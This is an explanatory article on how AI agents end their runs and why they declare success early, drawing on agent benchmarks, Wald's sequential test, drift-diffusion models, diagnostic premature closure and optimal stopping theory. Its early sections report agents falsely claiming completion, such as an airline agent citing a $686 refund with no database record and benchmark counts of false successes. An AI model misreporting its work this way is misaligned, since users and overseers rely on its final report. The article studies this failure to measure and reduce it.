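# How AI agents decide a task is finished and why they declare success early

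## How an agent's run ends

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. A user might ask it to fix a program or change a hotel booking, and the agent then works alone, sometimes for hours. In most systems, the model that does the work also decides when it is finished, and its final report may be all the user reads.

Some agents keep working after the task is done or has become impossible. Others report that the task is finished when part of it is still undone, which is harder to catch because nothing visibly breaks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer about a $686 refund when the airline's database has no record of one.

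### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs any tool calls in that text, keeps the history of the run and sets the condition that ends it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, or a message to the user. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model replies with a message instead.

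The model can judge its own progress only from what the prompt contains. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so when the history of a long run approaches that limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents on the company's Claude models, warns that specific instructions from early in the run may be lost in the summary. The agent can then judge its work against a shortened version of the request.

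The same documentation describes a small run. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. On the first turn, the model runs the test suite and gets three failures. On the second, it reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it writes that the bug is fixed and makes no tool call, and the run ends.

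The harness ended this run because the fourth reply had no tool call, not because the tests passed. If the model had written the same sentence after the second turn, before editing the code, the harness would have ended the run then too.

### Four ways to end a run

The simplest rule is to end the run when the model replies without calling a tool, and both Codex and Anthropic's toolkit use it. But such a reply doesn't always mean the task is finished. Bolin notes that it may be a follow-up question for the user. And according to *ReAct Agent*, a documentation page from the UK government's AI Security Institute, models sometimes write that they are about to call a tool and then fail to call it, which ends the run under this rule.

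The institute's evaluation software, Inspect, therefore gives the agent a `submit()` tool and by default waits for the agent to call it. If the model replies without any tool call, the harness sends a message telling it to carry on, or to submit if it believes the task is complete. Many benchmarks use an explicit finishing action like this, and some designers make it carry more information:

- In the robot-arm tasks that Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, set for agents, the `done` action takes a written report and a true-or-false claim of success.
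- Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, put coding agents in deliberately broken environments. Their `task_complete` action lets the agent mark its work as unverified, and in some runs a second tool hands the problem to a human.
- Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026), in *BABA-Bench*, simulate the work of getting a patient's care approved and delivered. Their `finish` action asks for a handoff that links each claim to evidence.

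A run can also end because it reaches a set limit. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* covers limits on time, messages, turns, cost and tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Inspect treats a run that reaches a limit as an early exit and still scores the work the agent left behind, though that work is nearly always wrong. Anthropic's toolkit doesn't limit turns or spending unless the developer adds a limit.

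The remaining runs end with an error. The connection to the model fails, someone cancels the request, or the history fills the context window, at which point Inspect stops the agent by default.

The labels that harnesses attach to these endings don't reliably show whether the task was completed. Anthropic's toolkit marks a run `success` when Claude finishes normally, which in practice means that the model stopped calling tools. A model that gives up after reading two files therefore gets the same label. A completed task can also be labeled an error. The toolkit's current version counts the closing message as a separate turn, so a developer who capped the `auth.ts` run at three turns would get repaired code, passing tests and the label `error_max_turns`.

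In the first two endings, the model that did the work decides that the task is finished. Some additions to the basic loop change this. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a proposal for agent harnesses, gives the decision to a check that the working agent cannot alter. Inspect can score a submission and send the agent back to try again, although by default it allows only one attempt. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares completion gates, which are rules in the harness that intercept an attempt to finish, with critics, which are separate models that examine the work before the harness accepts it.

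### What happened and what the agent reported

Any run ends with the task either done or not done, and with the agent claiming success, claiming failure, or making no claim. That gives six possible outcomes. The table below illustrates them with an agent that was asked to move a restaurant booking from Tuesday to Thursday.

| | Agent claims it is done | Agent claims it failed | Agent makes no claim |
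|---|---|---|---|
| **Task done** | *Verified success.* The booking is on Thursday and the agent says so. | *Underclaiming.* The booking is on Thursday, but the confirmation page timed out and the agent reports that the change failed. | *Carrying on after the goal.* The booking is on Thursday, but the agent keeps reopening the calendar until its turns run out. |
| **Task not done** | *False success.* The agent never pressed "save". It reports that the booking is on Thursday. | *Honest failure.* Thursday is full, and the agent reports that it could not move the booking. | *Cut off.* The agent is still looking for the booking when its turns run out. |

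Researchers and companies use several names for false success. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic's published model assessments score "false completion claims", while OpenAI's assessments list "overclaiming success".

Lyu and colleagues provide actual counts for all six cells, because a hidden checker inspects the simulated scene after each attempt and the agent never sees the result. Claude Opus 5, running in the benchmark's own harness, made 75 attempts. It completed the task in 37 of them, claiming success in 36, making no claim in one and never reporting failure. In the other 38, it failed the task, reporting failure in 14, claiming success in 13 and making no claim in 11.

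Those 13 false successes are 34% of the failed attempts, 17% of all attempts and 27% of the claims of success. Someone deciding whether to believe an agent's "done" needs the last percentage. Published figures usually use the first, and some also leave out the runs with no claim. In one of his two datasets, Advani excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent recorded no verdict.

The figures in the column for runs with no claim depend heavily on the budget. In the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, and 69 of those ended at a limit, so we don't know what it would have said. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that a missing claim can also be a failure of judgement. It tested agents that move around simulated houses and must end each task with a report. It measured W, the share of tasks in which the house ends up in the required state,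 and B, the share in which the final report is also correct. Two models had almost the same W, 40.4% and 39.9%, but their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. The model with the lower B, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 tasks, but in 201 of those it used up its steps without reporting, mostly by continuing to walk around.

Sorting runs into these cells is easy when the agent sets a true-or-false flag and harder when it writes prose. Advani sorted 1,730 failed customer-service conversations by searching the agent's last message for phrases claiming completion or admitting failure. In 361 of them, the message contained both kinds or neither.

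### Stopping early and claiming too much

Premature termination means that the agent chooses to end the run while required work is unfinished. False success means that it claims to have completed a task when the state of the files, database or world contradicts the claim. The two often occur together, but each also occurs without the other.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that stopped early in a multi-stage research project without making a false claim. After four turns and about 65 seconds, the agent, running on the model Qwen3.7-Max, announced that it was stopping, had completed the first stage (choosing a hypothesis) and was ready for its next instruction. It had written no experiment code and scored zero, but it never said that the project was finished.

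Conversely, an agent can falsely claim success without stopping early, but only if its run reaches the limit. Vasudevan and colleagues allow 150 actions per case, after which the agent can do no more work but may still use `finish` once. It could use that last action to report the case resolved when the patient's equipment still hasn't been ordered.

*DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can get published research code running. It reports 181 failed runs, of which the agent itself ended 102. The agent reported success in 60 of those 102 runs and partial success in 32. *DeployBench* classes both groups as errors of judgement about completion, but only the 60 are false successes in the sense used here, because an agent that reports partial success has admitted that something is missing.

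Some measures of early stopping record when an agent stopped but not what it believed. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), in which agents build a whole software project from a description, defines early termination as calling the finish action within 100 turns and attributes it to overconfidence. Under this definition, an agent that had actually completed the project in 90 turns would count as stopping early.

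Stopping before the task is finished is not always premature. If the source code folder is read-only and the agent has no right to change that, it cannot finish the work however long it tries, and it should stop and ask for help. Chen, Zhao and colleagues mark the step at which the agent has seen enough to know that only outside help will do. Handing over before that step is premature, for instance after a temporary fault that one retry would have cleared. Carrying on long after it is the opposite mistake. Under their approach, the right moment to stop depends on what the agent has observed, not on a fixed number of steps.

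### Calibration and discrimination

An agent that reports only "done" doesn't show how sure it was. One that thinks success is slightly more likely than not may write the same sentence as one that is almost certain. Researchers can instead ask the agent for the probability that the task is done and compare it with what a checker finds.

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds. For example, when it gives tasks an 80% chance of being done, about 80% of them are. Discrimination is how well an agent gives higher probabilities to its successes than to its failures. Suppose three agents each attempt ten tasks and complete six, stating a probability of success just before they stop work on each task.

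| | Stated for the 6 successes | Stated for the 4 failures | Average stated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% each time | 60% each time | 60% | 0.50 |
| Agent B | 95% each time | 90% each time | 93% | 1.00 |
| Agent C | 90% five times, 80% once | 90% once, 80% three times | 86% | 0.79 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, since it predicts a 60% chance of success and succeeds 60% of the time, but its forecasts are useless for picking out the four bad jobs. Agent B is badly overconfident, but it ranks every success above every failure, so anyone who knew its habits could separate them with a cutoff of 93%. Agent C has some of both problems. Its 90% forecasts are close, with five out of six jobs succeeding, but only one in four jobs succeeds when it predicts 80%.

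The last column, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Agent C's six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The success has the higher score in 15 pairs, the two are tied in 8, and the failure has the higher score in 1, so the AUROC is (15 + 4) / 24, or 0.79.

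Poor calibration is easier to fix, because a developer with enough past runs can learn how often this agent succeeds when it forecasts 90%, and adjust the forecast down. Adjusting doesn't help with Agent A, because its forecasts are all the same. Advani found the same problem in two real agent designs, which record "success" every time they finish, whatever the outcome, so the claim can't be used to tell which of their finished runs succeeded.

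An agent that could state good probabilities would still need a rule for using them. The rule should set how sure the agent must be before it stops, given that another check takes time and money and a wrong "done" may do much more harm. It should also define what counts as evidence. In the `auth.ts` run, the evidence was three passing tests. Many of the agents in *DeployBench* also ran a real check before they finished, but failed because they had tested the wrong thing or tested it too weakly.

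## How people decide they have enough evidence

How strongly the three passing tests in the `auth.ts` run support the fix depends on how likely a wrong fix would be to fail them. In the 1940s, the statisticians Abraham Wald and George Barnard independently developed a procedure for adding up evidence of this kind and deciding when to stop collecting it. Psychologists later used a continuous version to model how people make quick choices. The model describes those choices well, but it is much less clear whether it describes how people finish longer jobs, such as a doctor settling on a diagnosis.

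### Wald's sequential test

Wald's test chooses between two hypotheses, for instance that a software fix is right and that it is wrong. For each new observation, the decision-maker divides its probability if the fix is right by its probability if the fix is wrong. The result is the likelihood ratio, and the decision-maker adds its logarithm to a running total. The total rises with evidence that the fix is right and falls with evidence that it is wrong.

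The decision-maker stops when the total reaches one of two thresholds. The thresholds depend on two error rates the decision-maker will tolerate, the chance of accepting a wrong fix (α) and the chance of rejecting a right one (β).

- Accept the fix when the total rises to ln((1 − β) / α).
- Reject the fix when the total falls to ln(β / (1 − α)).

The first threshold, A, is the likelihood ratio at which the decision-maker accepts the fix. Any series of results that ends in acceptance is at least A times as probable if the fix is right as if it is wrong. Adding up all such series, the chance of accepting a right fix (1 − β) must be at least A times the chance of accepting a wrong one (α), so A can be at most (1 − β) / α. Wald set A equal to that limit. This is approximate because the ratio usually jumps slightly past the threshold instead of landing on it.

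If both error rates are 5%, the thresholds are 2.94 and −2.94. If the fix was equally likely to be right or wrong before testing, a total of 2.94 means it is now 95% likely to be right.

Suppose a test passes 95% of the time if the fix is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong. Each pass adds ln(0.95 / 0.60), or 0.46, so reaching the threshold of 2.94 takes seven independent passes. Three passes would make the fix only 80% likely to be right. A failure adds ln(0.05 / 0.40), or −2.08, which cancels more than four passes. A stricter test that passes only 5% of wrong fixes would reach the threshold with a single pass.

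A decision-maker can follow this rule and still stop too early if the numbers going into it are wrong. For example, rerunning an identical deterministic test adds no evidence. Once the test has passed, it will pass again whether or not the fix is right, so the likelihood ratio of the second pass is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Someone who counted seven reruns as independent passes would be 96% sure of a fix that is only 61% likely to be right. Mistaking the weak test for the strict one causes the same overconfidence after a single run.

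The starting belief also affects how many passes are needed. If someone thinks before testing that the fix is 80% likely to be right, the total starts at ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, and they need only four passes from the weak test. If the fix really had only a 50% chance of being right, those four passes leave it 86% likely to be right, not 95%.

When the inputs are correct, no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) credits the proof to Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz in 1948. But the proof assumes independent observations and two hypotheses with known probabilities. *A Normative Theory of Decision Making From Multiple Stimuli* (Shvartsman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that most real decisions don't meet these conditions. There may be many hypotheses, the situation may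 change, and the decision-maker may not know how likely each observation is. In such cases, a fixed threshold can be anything from nearly optimal to arbitrarily bad.

### The drift-diffusion model

If the observations become smaller and more frequent, the running total turns into a continuous, jittery path. The drift-diffusion model describes that path with one equation:

dx = v dt + σ dW

Here x is the evidence so far, and dx is its change over a short time dt. The drift rate v is the average speed at which evidence moves toward the correct answer, while σ dW is random noise of size σ. The path starts at 0, and the person responds when it reaches a boundary at a or −a. Noise sometimes carries it to the wrong one. Bogacz and colleagues give the error rate and the mean decision time:

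- Error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va / σ²))
- Mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(va / σ²)

The quantity 2va / σ² is the log likelihood ratio at the boundary, so the model is Wald's test in continuous time. The table below applies the formulas to different drift rates and boundaries, with σ fixed at 1 and time in arbitrary units.

| Drift rate v | Boundary a | Error rate | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
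| 1 | 2 | 2% | 1.93 |
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 27% | 0.92 |

Cutting the boundary from 1 to 0.5 raises the error rate from 12% to 27% but reduces decision time by more than two-thirds, which is an example of the speed–accuracy trade-off.

The last two rows have the same error rate for different reasons. In one, the person demands too little evidence and answers quickly. In the other, the person is as careful as in the second row, but the evidence is poor and the answer takes four times as long. Psychologists also measure time because error rates alone can't separate the two cases. The remedies differ too, since the careless person needs a higher threshold and the careful one needs better evidence.

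The drift rate depends on the quality of the evidence. Howard, Luzardo and Tiganj (2018), in *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space*, describe it as the log likelihood ratio that each new sample adds on average. In the software example, when the fix is right, a run of the weak test adds 0.33 on average, because most runs add a little but an occasional run subtracts a lot. A run of the strict test adds 2.65 on average, so its drift rate is eight times as high. The starting point represents the prior belief, and moving it toward one boundary makes the answer at that boundary faster and more likely.

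### Fast errors and slow errors

In real data, errors and correct answers almost never take the same average time, although the simple model predicts that they should. If the path starts midway between the boundaries and the drift rate has the same size on every trial, reaching a boundary always represents the same weight of evidence, however long it took. Quick answers are then wrong exactly as often as slow ones, so errors take as long on average as correct answers.

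In *The Diffusion Decision Model*, Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) note that errors tend to be slower than correct answers when the task is hard or the instructions stress accuracy, and faster when the task is easy or the instructions stress speed. Two additions to the diffusion model reproduce this pattern.

Letting the drift rate vary from trial to trial makes errors slower on average than correct answers. Ratcliff and McKoon illustrate this with an equal mix of easy trials, which take 400 milliseconds and go wrong 5% of the time, and hard trials, which take 600 milliseconds and go wrong 20% of the time. Within each kind, errors and correct answers are equally fast. But four-fifths of the errors come from the hard trials, so the average error takes 560 milliseconds and the average correct answer about 490.

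Letting the starting point vary across trials produces fast errors. On some trials, the path starts near the wrong boundary, where a little noise is enough to push it over. In Ratcliff and McKoon's illustration, 20% of these trials end in an error, compared with 2% of those that start near the correct boundary. Most errors therefore come from trials where the path has only a short distance to travel to the wrong boundary. One proposed cause of the variation is that people begin accumulating before the stimulus appears, when there is only noise.

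Both kinds of variation can be present at once, and the distance between the boundaries then determines which has more effect. Ratcliff and McKoon simulated a starting point that varied over a range of 0.07. When the boundaries were 0.16 apart, that range was relatively small and errors were slow. When they were 0.08 apart, the starting point could fall almost anywhere between them, and errors became fast. Telling people to hurry could therefore turn slow errors into fast ones without changing how well they see the stimulus.

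### Experiments on quick decisions

Many tests of the model use a display of moving dots. Some dots move together to the left or right while the others move at random, and the participant reports the shared direction. Making fewer dots move together weakens the evidence, so it should lower the drift rate but not change the boundaries.

Ratcliff and McKoon ran this task with 15 students, who made 960 decisions each. The chance that any given dot moved in the shared direction ranged from 5% to 50%. From the hardest displays to the easiest, accuracy rose from 58% to 94% and the mean response time fell from about 660 to 550 milliseconds. Harder displays delayed the slowest responses by as much as 300 milliseconds but the quickest by less than 40. The model predicts this pattern when only the drift rate changes, because a weaker drift adds the most time to paths that were already slow.

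In a second experiment with the same kind of task, students had to answer as accurately as possible in some blocks of trials and as quickly as possible in others. This should move the boundaries but leave the drift rate unchanged. Narrower boundaries shorten every path, so the quickest responses should speed up by about half as much as the slowest. A change in drift rate shifts the quickest responses only about a quarter as much as the slowest. *Vision for the blind*, a later study of how well researchers can infer these settings from data, reports that Ratcliff and McKoon found both fast and slow errors and could account for them by varying drift and starting point together.

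Recordings from monkeys doing the dot task suggest that something similar happens in the brain. In one region involved in eye movements, neurons that favor the chosen direction fire faster as the decision proceeds, and their firing rate rises more steeply when more dots move together. Howard and colleagues note that the rate is about the same when the animal responds, however difficult the task, as if the animal responds once the rate reaches a threshold.

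### Where the model fits badly

The model predicts that the distribution of response times will have a long tail of slow responses, as it does in humans. In one prominent set of monkey data, however, the distribution was nearly symmetric. Ratcliff and McKoon describe an alternative model in which evidence builds up faster as the trial goes on, which matches those data better.

Even with varying drift and starting points, the model fits human data imperfectly. *Vision for the blind* raised the cutoff for discarding fast guesses from 200 to 280 milliseconds to improve the fit, but its model still had trouble with the quickest errors under speed instructions. Shvartsman and colleagues note that the extra variation makes the model describe people more accurately but weakens its link to Wald's optimal test.

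The boundaries may not be constant either. Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues explain in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* (2019) that constant boundaries are optimal if the noise and the cost of time stay the same and the drift can take only two values, one for each answer. If some trials are harder than others, the best boundary may fall over time. Several researchers have let the boundary change to explain why slow answers are more often wrong.

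The model's most important limit for longer tasks is duration. Ratcliff and McKoon advise using it only for single-stage decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average. In *Modeling response times for two choice decisions*, Ratcliff and Rouder (1998) suggest that much longer decisions probably involve several attempts, some of which end without an answer. Fixing a program involves many such decisions, and new evidence arrives only when the programmer decides to look for it.

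Researchers have extended the model somewhat beyond the laboratory. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply evidence accumulation to drivers and pedestrians deciding, for example, when to brake or cross a road. In nearly all of them, the drift rate changed as the traffic situation developed. In several comparisons, evidence accumulation explained response timing better than a fixed delay or a threshold on what the person could see at that moment. But accumulation models did not consistently beat other kinds of models, and most of the publications did not test their models on new data.

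### Premature closure in medical diagnosis

Doctors make an error called premature closure when they settle on a diagnosis and stop considering reasonable alternatives. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors, 33 of which involved a death. Most had several causes, and premature closure was the most common one. Lack of knowledge was an uncommon cause.

Earlier studies found the same error in written work. *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning* (Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini, 1985) asked physicians, residents and medical students to list the problems in three case summaries, and many reached conclusions too early. *Premature Conclusions in the Diagnosis of Iron-deficiency Anemia* (Dubeau, Voytovich and Rippey, 1986) audited patient records and found that the evidence did not seem to justify the diagnosis in 24 of 35 cases. Doctors at all levels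 of training made these errors, and other physicians readily accepted the conclusions and based treatment on them.

These studies identify premature closure by judging afterwards that a conclusion rested on too little evidence. They do not measure when the doctor stopped thinking. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure premature closure directly through reading time. In the study, 58 medical students read 12 written cases, some of which contained a striking but misleading detail, such as a history of prostate cancer in a patient with liver cirrhosis.

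| Misleading detail | Mean accuracy (0 to 1) | Share of answers that matched the misleading detail | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 13% | 0.49 seconds |
| At the start | 0.11 | 33% | 0.44 seconds |
| At the end | 0.17 | 30% | 0.46 seconds |

Students who met the misleading detail at the start read about 11% faster than those who never met it. When it came at the end, reading time did not differ significantly from the cases without it, although accuracy still dropped. This suggests that the detail did not make students weigh two diagnoses against each other, which should have slowed them down.

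It looks as if early information moved the students most of the way to the wrong decision boundary. But they had to click through every section before answering, so the study measured how quickly they skimmed, not when they would have stopped. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have kept reading to confirm their first idea. The instructions also told students to imagine a busy emergency room and stated that "the first impression is often correct", which may have encouraged the behavior under study.

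*Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, a patient-simulator experiment, came closer to measuring when doctors stop looking. Researchers randomly assigned some participants to receive a diagnosis before they met the patient. Those participants asked fewer questions about the patient's history, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong, and rarely probed the diagnosis itself. In Wald's terms, a colleague's diagnosis moves the starting point. Asking less is reasonable if colleagues are usually right, but it leads to a wrong conclusion when they are wrong.

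None of this work tests the drift-diffusion model. Al Essa and colleagues compared average reading times using a standard regression method, and an audit of patient records contains no decision times to fit the model to. Fitting the model well also requires many similar decisions from each person. Ratcliff and McKoon had 960 decisions per student, while Al Essa and colleagues had 12.

### Satisfaction of search in radiology

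Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image become more likely to miss a second. In the 1960s, researchers called this effect satisfaction of search and proposed that radiologists stop looking because the first discovery satisfies them. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) review the later evidence in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, and much of it goes against that explanation.

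In the first direct test, in 1991, Kevin Berbaum and colleagues found that radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, yet still missed more. Later eye-tracking work with simpler images showed that people rarely stop searching immediately after the first find. There are two main rival explanations. One is that finding a target primes people to look for similar ones. The other is that keeping the first target in mind uses up attention and memory. In support of the second explanation, people missed fewer later targets when the first was removed from the display after they found it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* calls the explanation that people stop searching too early incorrect.

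Total time can hide early stopping, though, because a second abnormality takes time to examine and report. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore separated searching from reporting. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and asked 60 people without medical training to find them all. A scene could contain an obvious face, a faint one, both or neither. Participants found the faint face 58% of the time when it was alone, but only 48% when the scene also had an obvious face. When they missed the faint face, they had searched for 16.5 seconds if it was alone, but only 12.8 seconds in total if they had already found the obvious one.

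Participants who kept searching longer after finding an obvious face tended to have a smaller drop in detection of the faint face (a correlation of −0.32). Among eighteen radiologists, detection of the faint face also fell, from 69% to 50%, though a programming error prevented the researchers from separating the radiologists' search time from their reporting time.

Some of this early stopping was sensible. Of the 60 scenes, 36 had an obvious face, and 12 of those also had a faint one. Of the other 24 scenes, 12 had a faint face. So for someone who never missed an obvious face, the chance that a faint one remained was one in three after finding an obvious face and one in two after finding nothing. Participants knew only that each scene had zero, one or two faces, but they may have learned the proportions as they went. If they did, a searcher using Wald's test would start closer to concluding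 "nothing left" after the first find, and would stop sooner. The detection rates show how many more faces people missed by stopping early, but not whether stopping was a mistake, which depends on how bad a miss is compared with a few more seconds of searching.

Hollingworth and colleagues compared average times and correlations and did not fit a diffusion model either. Bontje and colleagues mention that other researchers have applied evidence accumulation models to tasks where people discriminate between medical images. Deciding that an image contains nothing more is a different problem, because the searcher chooses where to look next and no single observation proves that the search is complete.

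### When people stop gathering information

What people expect to find affects how long they look. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers sometimes asked participants who had found one target whether they expected a second. Those who tended to expect one searched for longer. People also miss rare targets more often. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an experiment in which detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of images with a target dropped from 50% to 1%. Both results fit the idea of a starting point that reflects experience, but neither shows that people add up evidence as Wald's test does.

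There is also no settled account of how people choose a threshold. Bogacz and colleagues list several competing theories, the earliest from 1965. They calculate the threshold that would earn the most reward per unit of time and judge real behavior against it.

People also sometimes collect the wrong evidence. To judge what a symptom indicates, a doctor needs to know how common it is both in patients with the suspected disease and in patients with the alternative. Psychologists have given people two hypotheses and two findings and let them request two of the four relevant probabilities. To compare the hypotheses, they needed the probability of the same finding under each one. Most people requested a different pair and drew a conclusion anyway.

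## When it pays to stop

Anyone using Wald's test must choose the error rates before setting a threshold. Optimal stopping theory, which grew out of Wald's work, instead derives the threshold from the harm a wrong answer would do and the resources needed to gather more evidence. It therefore provides a standard for judging whether an agent stopped too early or too late.

### One more step or stop now

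*Optimal Stopping and Applications*, a textbook chapter, defines a stopping problem by a series of observations and the loss or reward from stopping after each one. The decision-maker knows in advance how probable each observation is, but can use only past observations to decide when to stop.

Take the software fix again, and let p be the current probability that it is right. Stopping now means accepting or rejecting the fix, and S(p) is the expected loss from the better of those two choices. Running another test costs c and moves p to a new value p′. The lowest expected loss that any stopping rule can achieve from this point is then:

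V(p) = min{ S(p), c + E[V(p′)] }

E is the average over the possible test results. This equation is the Bellman recursion for stopping. The decision-maker should stop when S(p) is no larger than the other term. V appears on both sides because the value of a test depends on making good decisions after it. If there is a deadline, stopping is compulsory at that point, so V equals S there, and the recursion can work back from it one step at a time.

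Working backwards quickly becomes impractical, since 20 observations with ten possible values each have 10²⁰ possible histories. A common shortcut is to compare stopping now with taking one more step and then stopping. If one more step is better, continuing is certainly right, but if it isn't, taking several more steps might still be better than stopping. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a later chapter of the same textbook, gives an example in which the reward is 1 for stopping immediately, 0 for stopping after one step and 2 for stopping after two. Someone who looks only one step ahead stops immediately and gets 1 instead of 2. An agent could make this mistake if it had to install a test runner before it could run any tests, because the installation takes a step and reveals nothing by itself.

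The shortcut gives the best rule in monotone problems, where once it favors stopping, it will favor stopping at every later step, whatever happens. (If there is no deadline, some further technical conditions apply.)

### Constant and falling thresholds

When the choice is between two fixed answers, a constant threshold is best if each observation costs the same, its reliability is known and there is no deadline. *Applications. Markov Models*, another chapter of the textbook, explains why. After each observation, the decision-maker faces the same problem as at the start, except that p has changed and the money already spent can't be recovered. The right decision therefore depends on p, not on how long the search has lasted.

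*Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) studies people who don't know how much better one option is than the other. Suppose someone has spent a long time choosing between two snacks and the evidence is still evenly balanced. If they knew that one snack was better by a fixed amount, they would have to attribute the balance to noise, and would be as unsure which was better as when they began. If they didn't know the size of the difference, they would conclude that the snacks are about equally good. They should then pick one, because picking the wrong one would matter little.

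Fudenberg and colleagues assume that the person's initial beliefs about each option follow a normal distribution and that time has a constant cost. They prove that the difference in expected value needed to justify stopping then falls steadily to zero. The threshold on the accumulated evidence also goes to zero, although it need not fall at every moment. For long decisions, it is close to:

b(t) = 1 / (2c(1/σ₀² + t/α²))

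Here c is the penalty per unit of time, σ₀² is the variance of the initial beliefs and α is the noise in the evidence. If c is 0.05 and both σ₀ and α are 1, the threshold is about 2 at time 4, 1 at time 9 and 0.5 at time 19.

The threshold also falls because each new observation changes someone's estimate less as evidence accumulates. It still falls when the person knows what is at stake but not how informative the evidence is, though more slowly, in proportion to 1/√t instead of 1/t. An agent checking a fix is closer to this second position, because the fix is either right or wrong however good the tests are. If 20 tests have left the question open, the tests are probably weak and running more may not be worthwhile.

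A deadline also lowers the threshold for stopping, so an agent with a turn limit may have good reason to accept less certainty late in a run. That justifies ending the run, but not claiming success. If the tests can't show whether the fix works, the agent can stop and report that they were inconclusive.

### When the agent's work changes the answer

In the problems above, the right answer is fixed before the decision-maker starts looking. An agent starts with an unfinished task and changes the work as it tries to finish it, so its early evidence may be out of date. An agent that concludes the task is not done also usually has reason to keep working, whereas Wald's test ends when the evidence reaches the lower threshold.

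A closer model is quickest detection, which the mathematician Albert Shiryaev studied in the 1960s. Someone monitors a series of measurements, such as a patient's pulse, whose pattern will change at an unknown moment. They want to raise an alarm soon after the change but not before it. For an agent, the change is the task's completion, and the alarm is the agent's claim that the task is complete. A false alarm is a false success, and a delay means the agent keeps working after it has reached the goal.

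Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, set out the solution. Let p be the probability that the change has already happened, and ρ the chance that it happens at the next step if it hasn't yet. Each step updates p in two stages:

- **Allow for progress:** q = p + (1 − p)ρ
- **Add the new evidence:** p′ = qR / (qR + 1 − q)

R is the likelihood ratio of the observation, comparing the task being done with it not being done.

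Suppose an agent estimates a 50% chance that its task is done, and each edit has a 20% chance of completing an unfinished task. One more edit raises the probability to 60%. The agent then runs the weak test from the earlier example, which passes 95% of the time if the fix is right and 60% if it is wrong. A pass raises the probability to 70%, and a failure lowers it to 16%. Rerunning a deterministic test can be informative here because the code has changed since the last run.

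The Bellman recursion for this problem is:

J(p) = min{ λ(1 − p), p + E[J(p′)] }

J(p) is the lowest achievable expected loss, and λ is the number of wasted steps that would be as bad as one false alarm. Waiting one more step adds p to the expected loss, rather than 1, because the step is wasted only if the task was already done. Shiryaev proved that the best rule is to stop when p first reaches a fixed threshold. Setting the threshold at 1 − α keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below α.

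Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated this rule for a noisy measurement whose average rose from 0 to 1 while its standard deviation stayed at 1. The change had a 1% chance of happening at each step.

| Threshold for p | Chance of a false alarm | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 12% | 6.9 |
| 0.90 | 5.9% | 8.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.56% | 13.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.056% | 18.6 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by about five steps. Detection takes much longer when the evidence is weak. In one example where the average rose by only 0.1, detecting the change took about 500 steps, even with a threshold of 0.8.

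The proof assumes that observations are independent apart from the change, and that the change is equally likely at every step until it happens. Neither assumption is likely to hold for an agent. But according to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey of the field, the same kind of rule is close to optimal under much broader conditions if the allowed chance of a false alarm is very small.

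### Where quickest detection fits badly

Shiryaev's model treats the change as permanent, but an agent can break finished work. If each further edit has a chance δ of doing so, the progress stage becomes:

q = p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)ρ

Suppose ρ is 20% and δ is 5%. An agent that is 95% sure its task is done should be only 91% sure after one more edit. If it keeps editing without checking, the probability that the task is done settles at ρ / (ρ + δ), or 80%. In Shiryaev's model, that probability would approach 100%. An agent that ignores the risk of breakage will therefore trust an old test result too much.

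The risk of breaking things is also a good reason to stop sooner. *Applications. Markov Models* analyses a business whose accumulated returns fall to zero whenever it fails. Under the chapter's formula, if returns average 1 per period and each period costs 0.1, the owner should retire once accumulated returns reach about 22 if the chance of failure is 10% per period, or about 10 if it is 20%.

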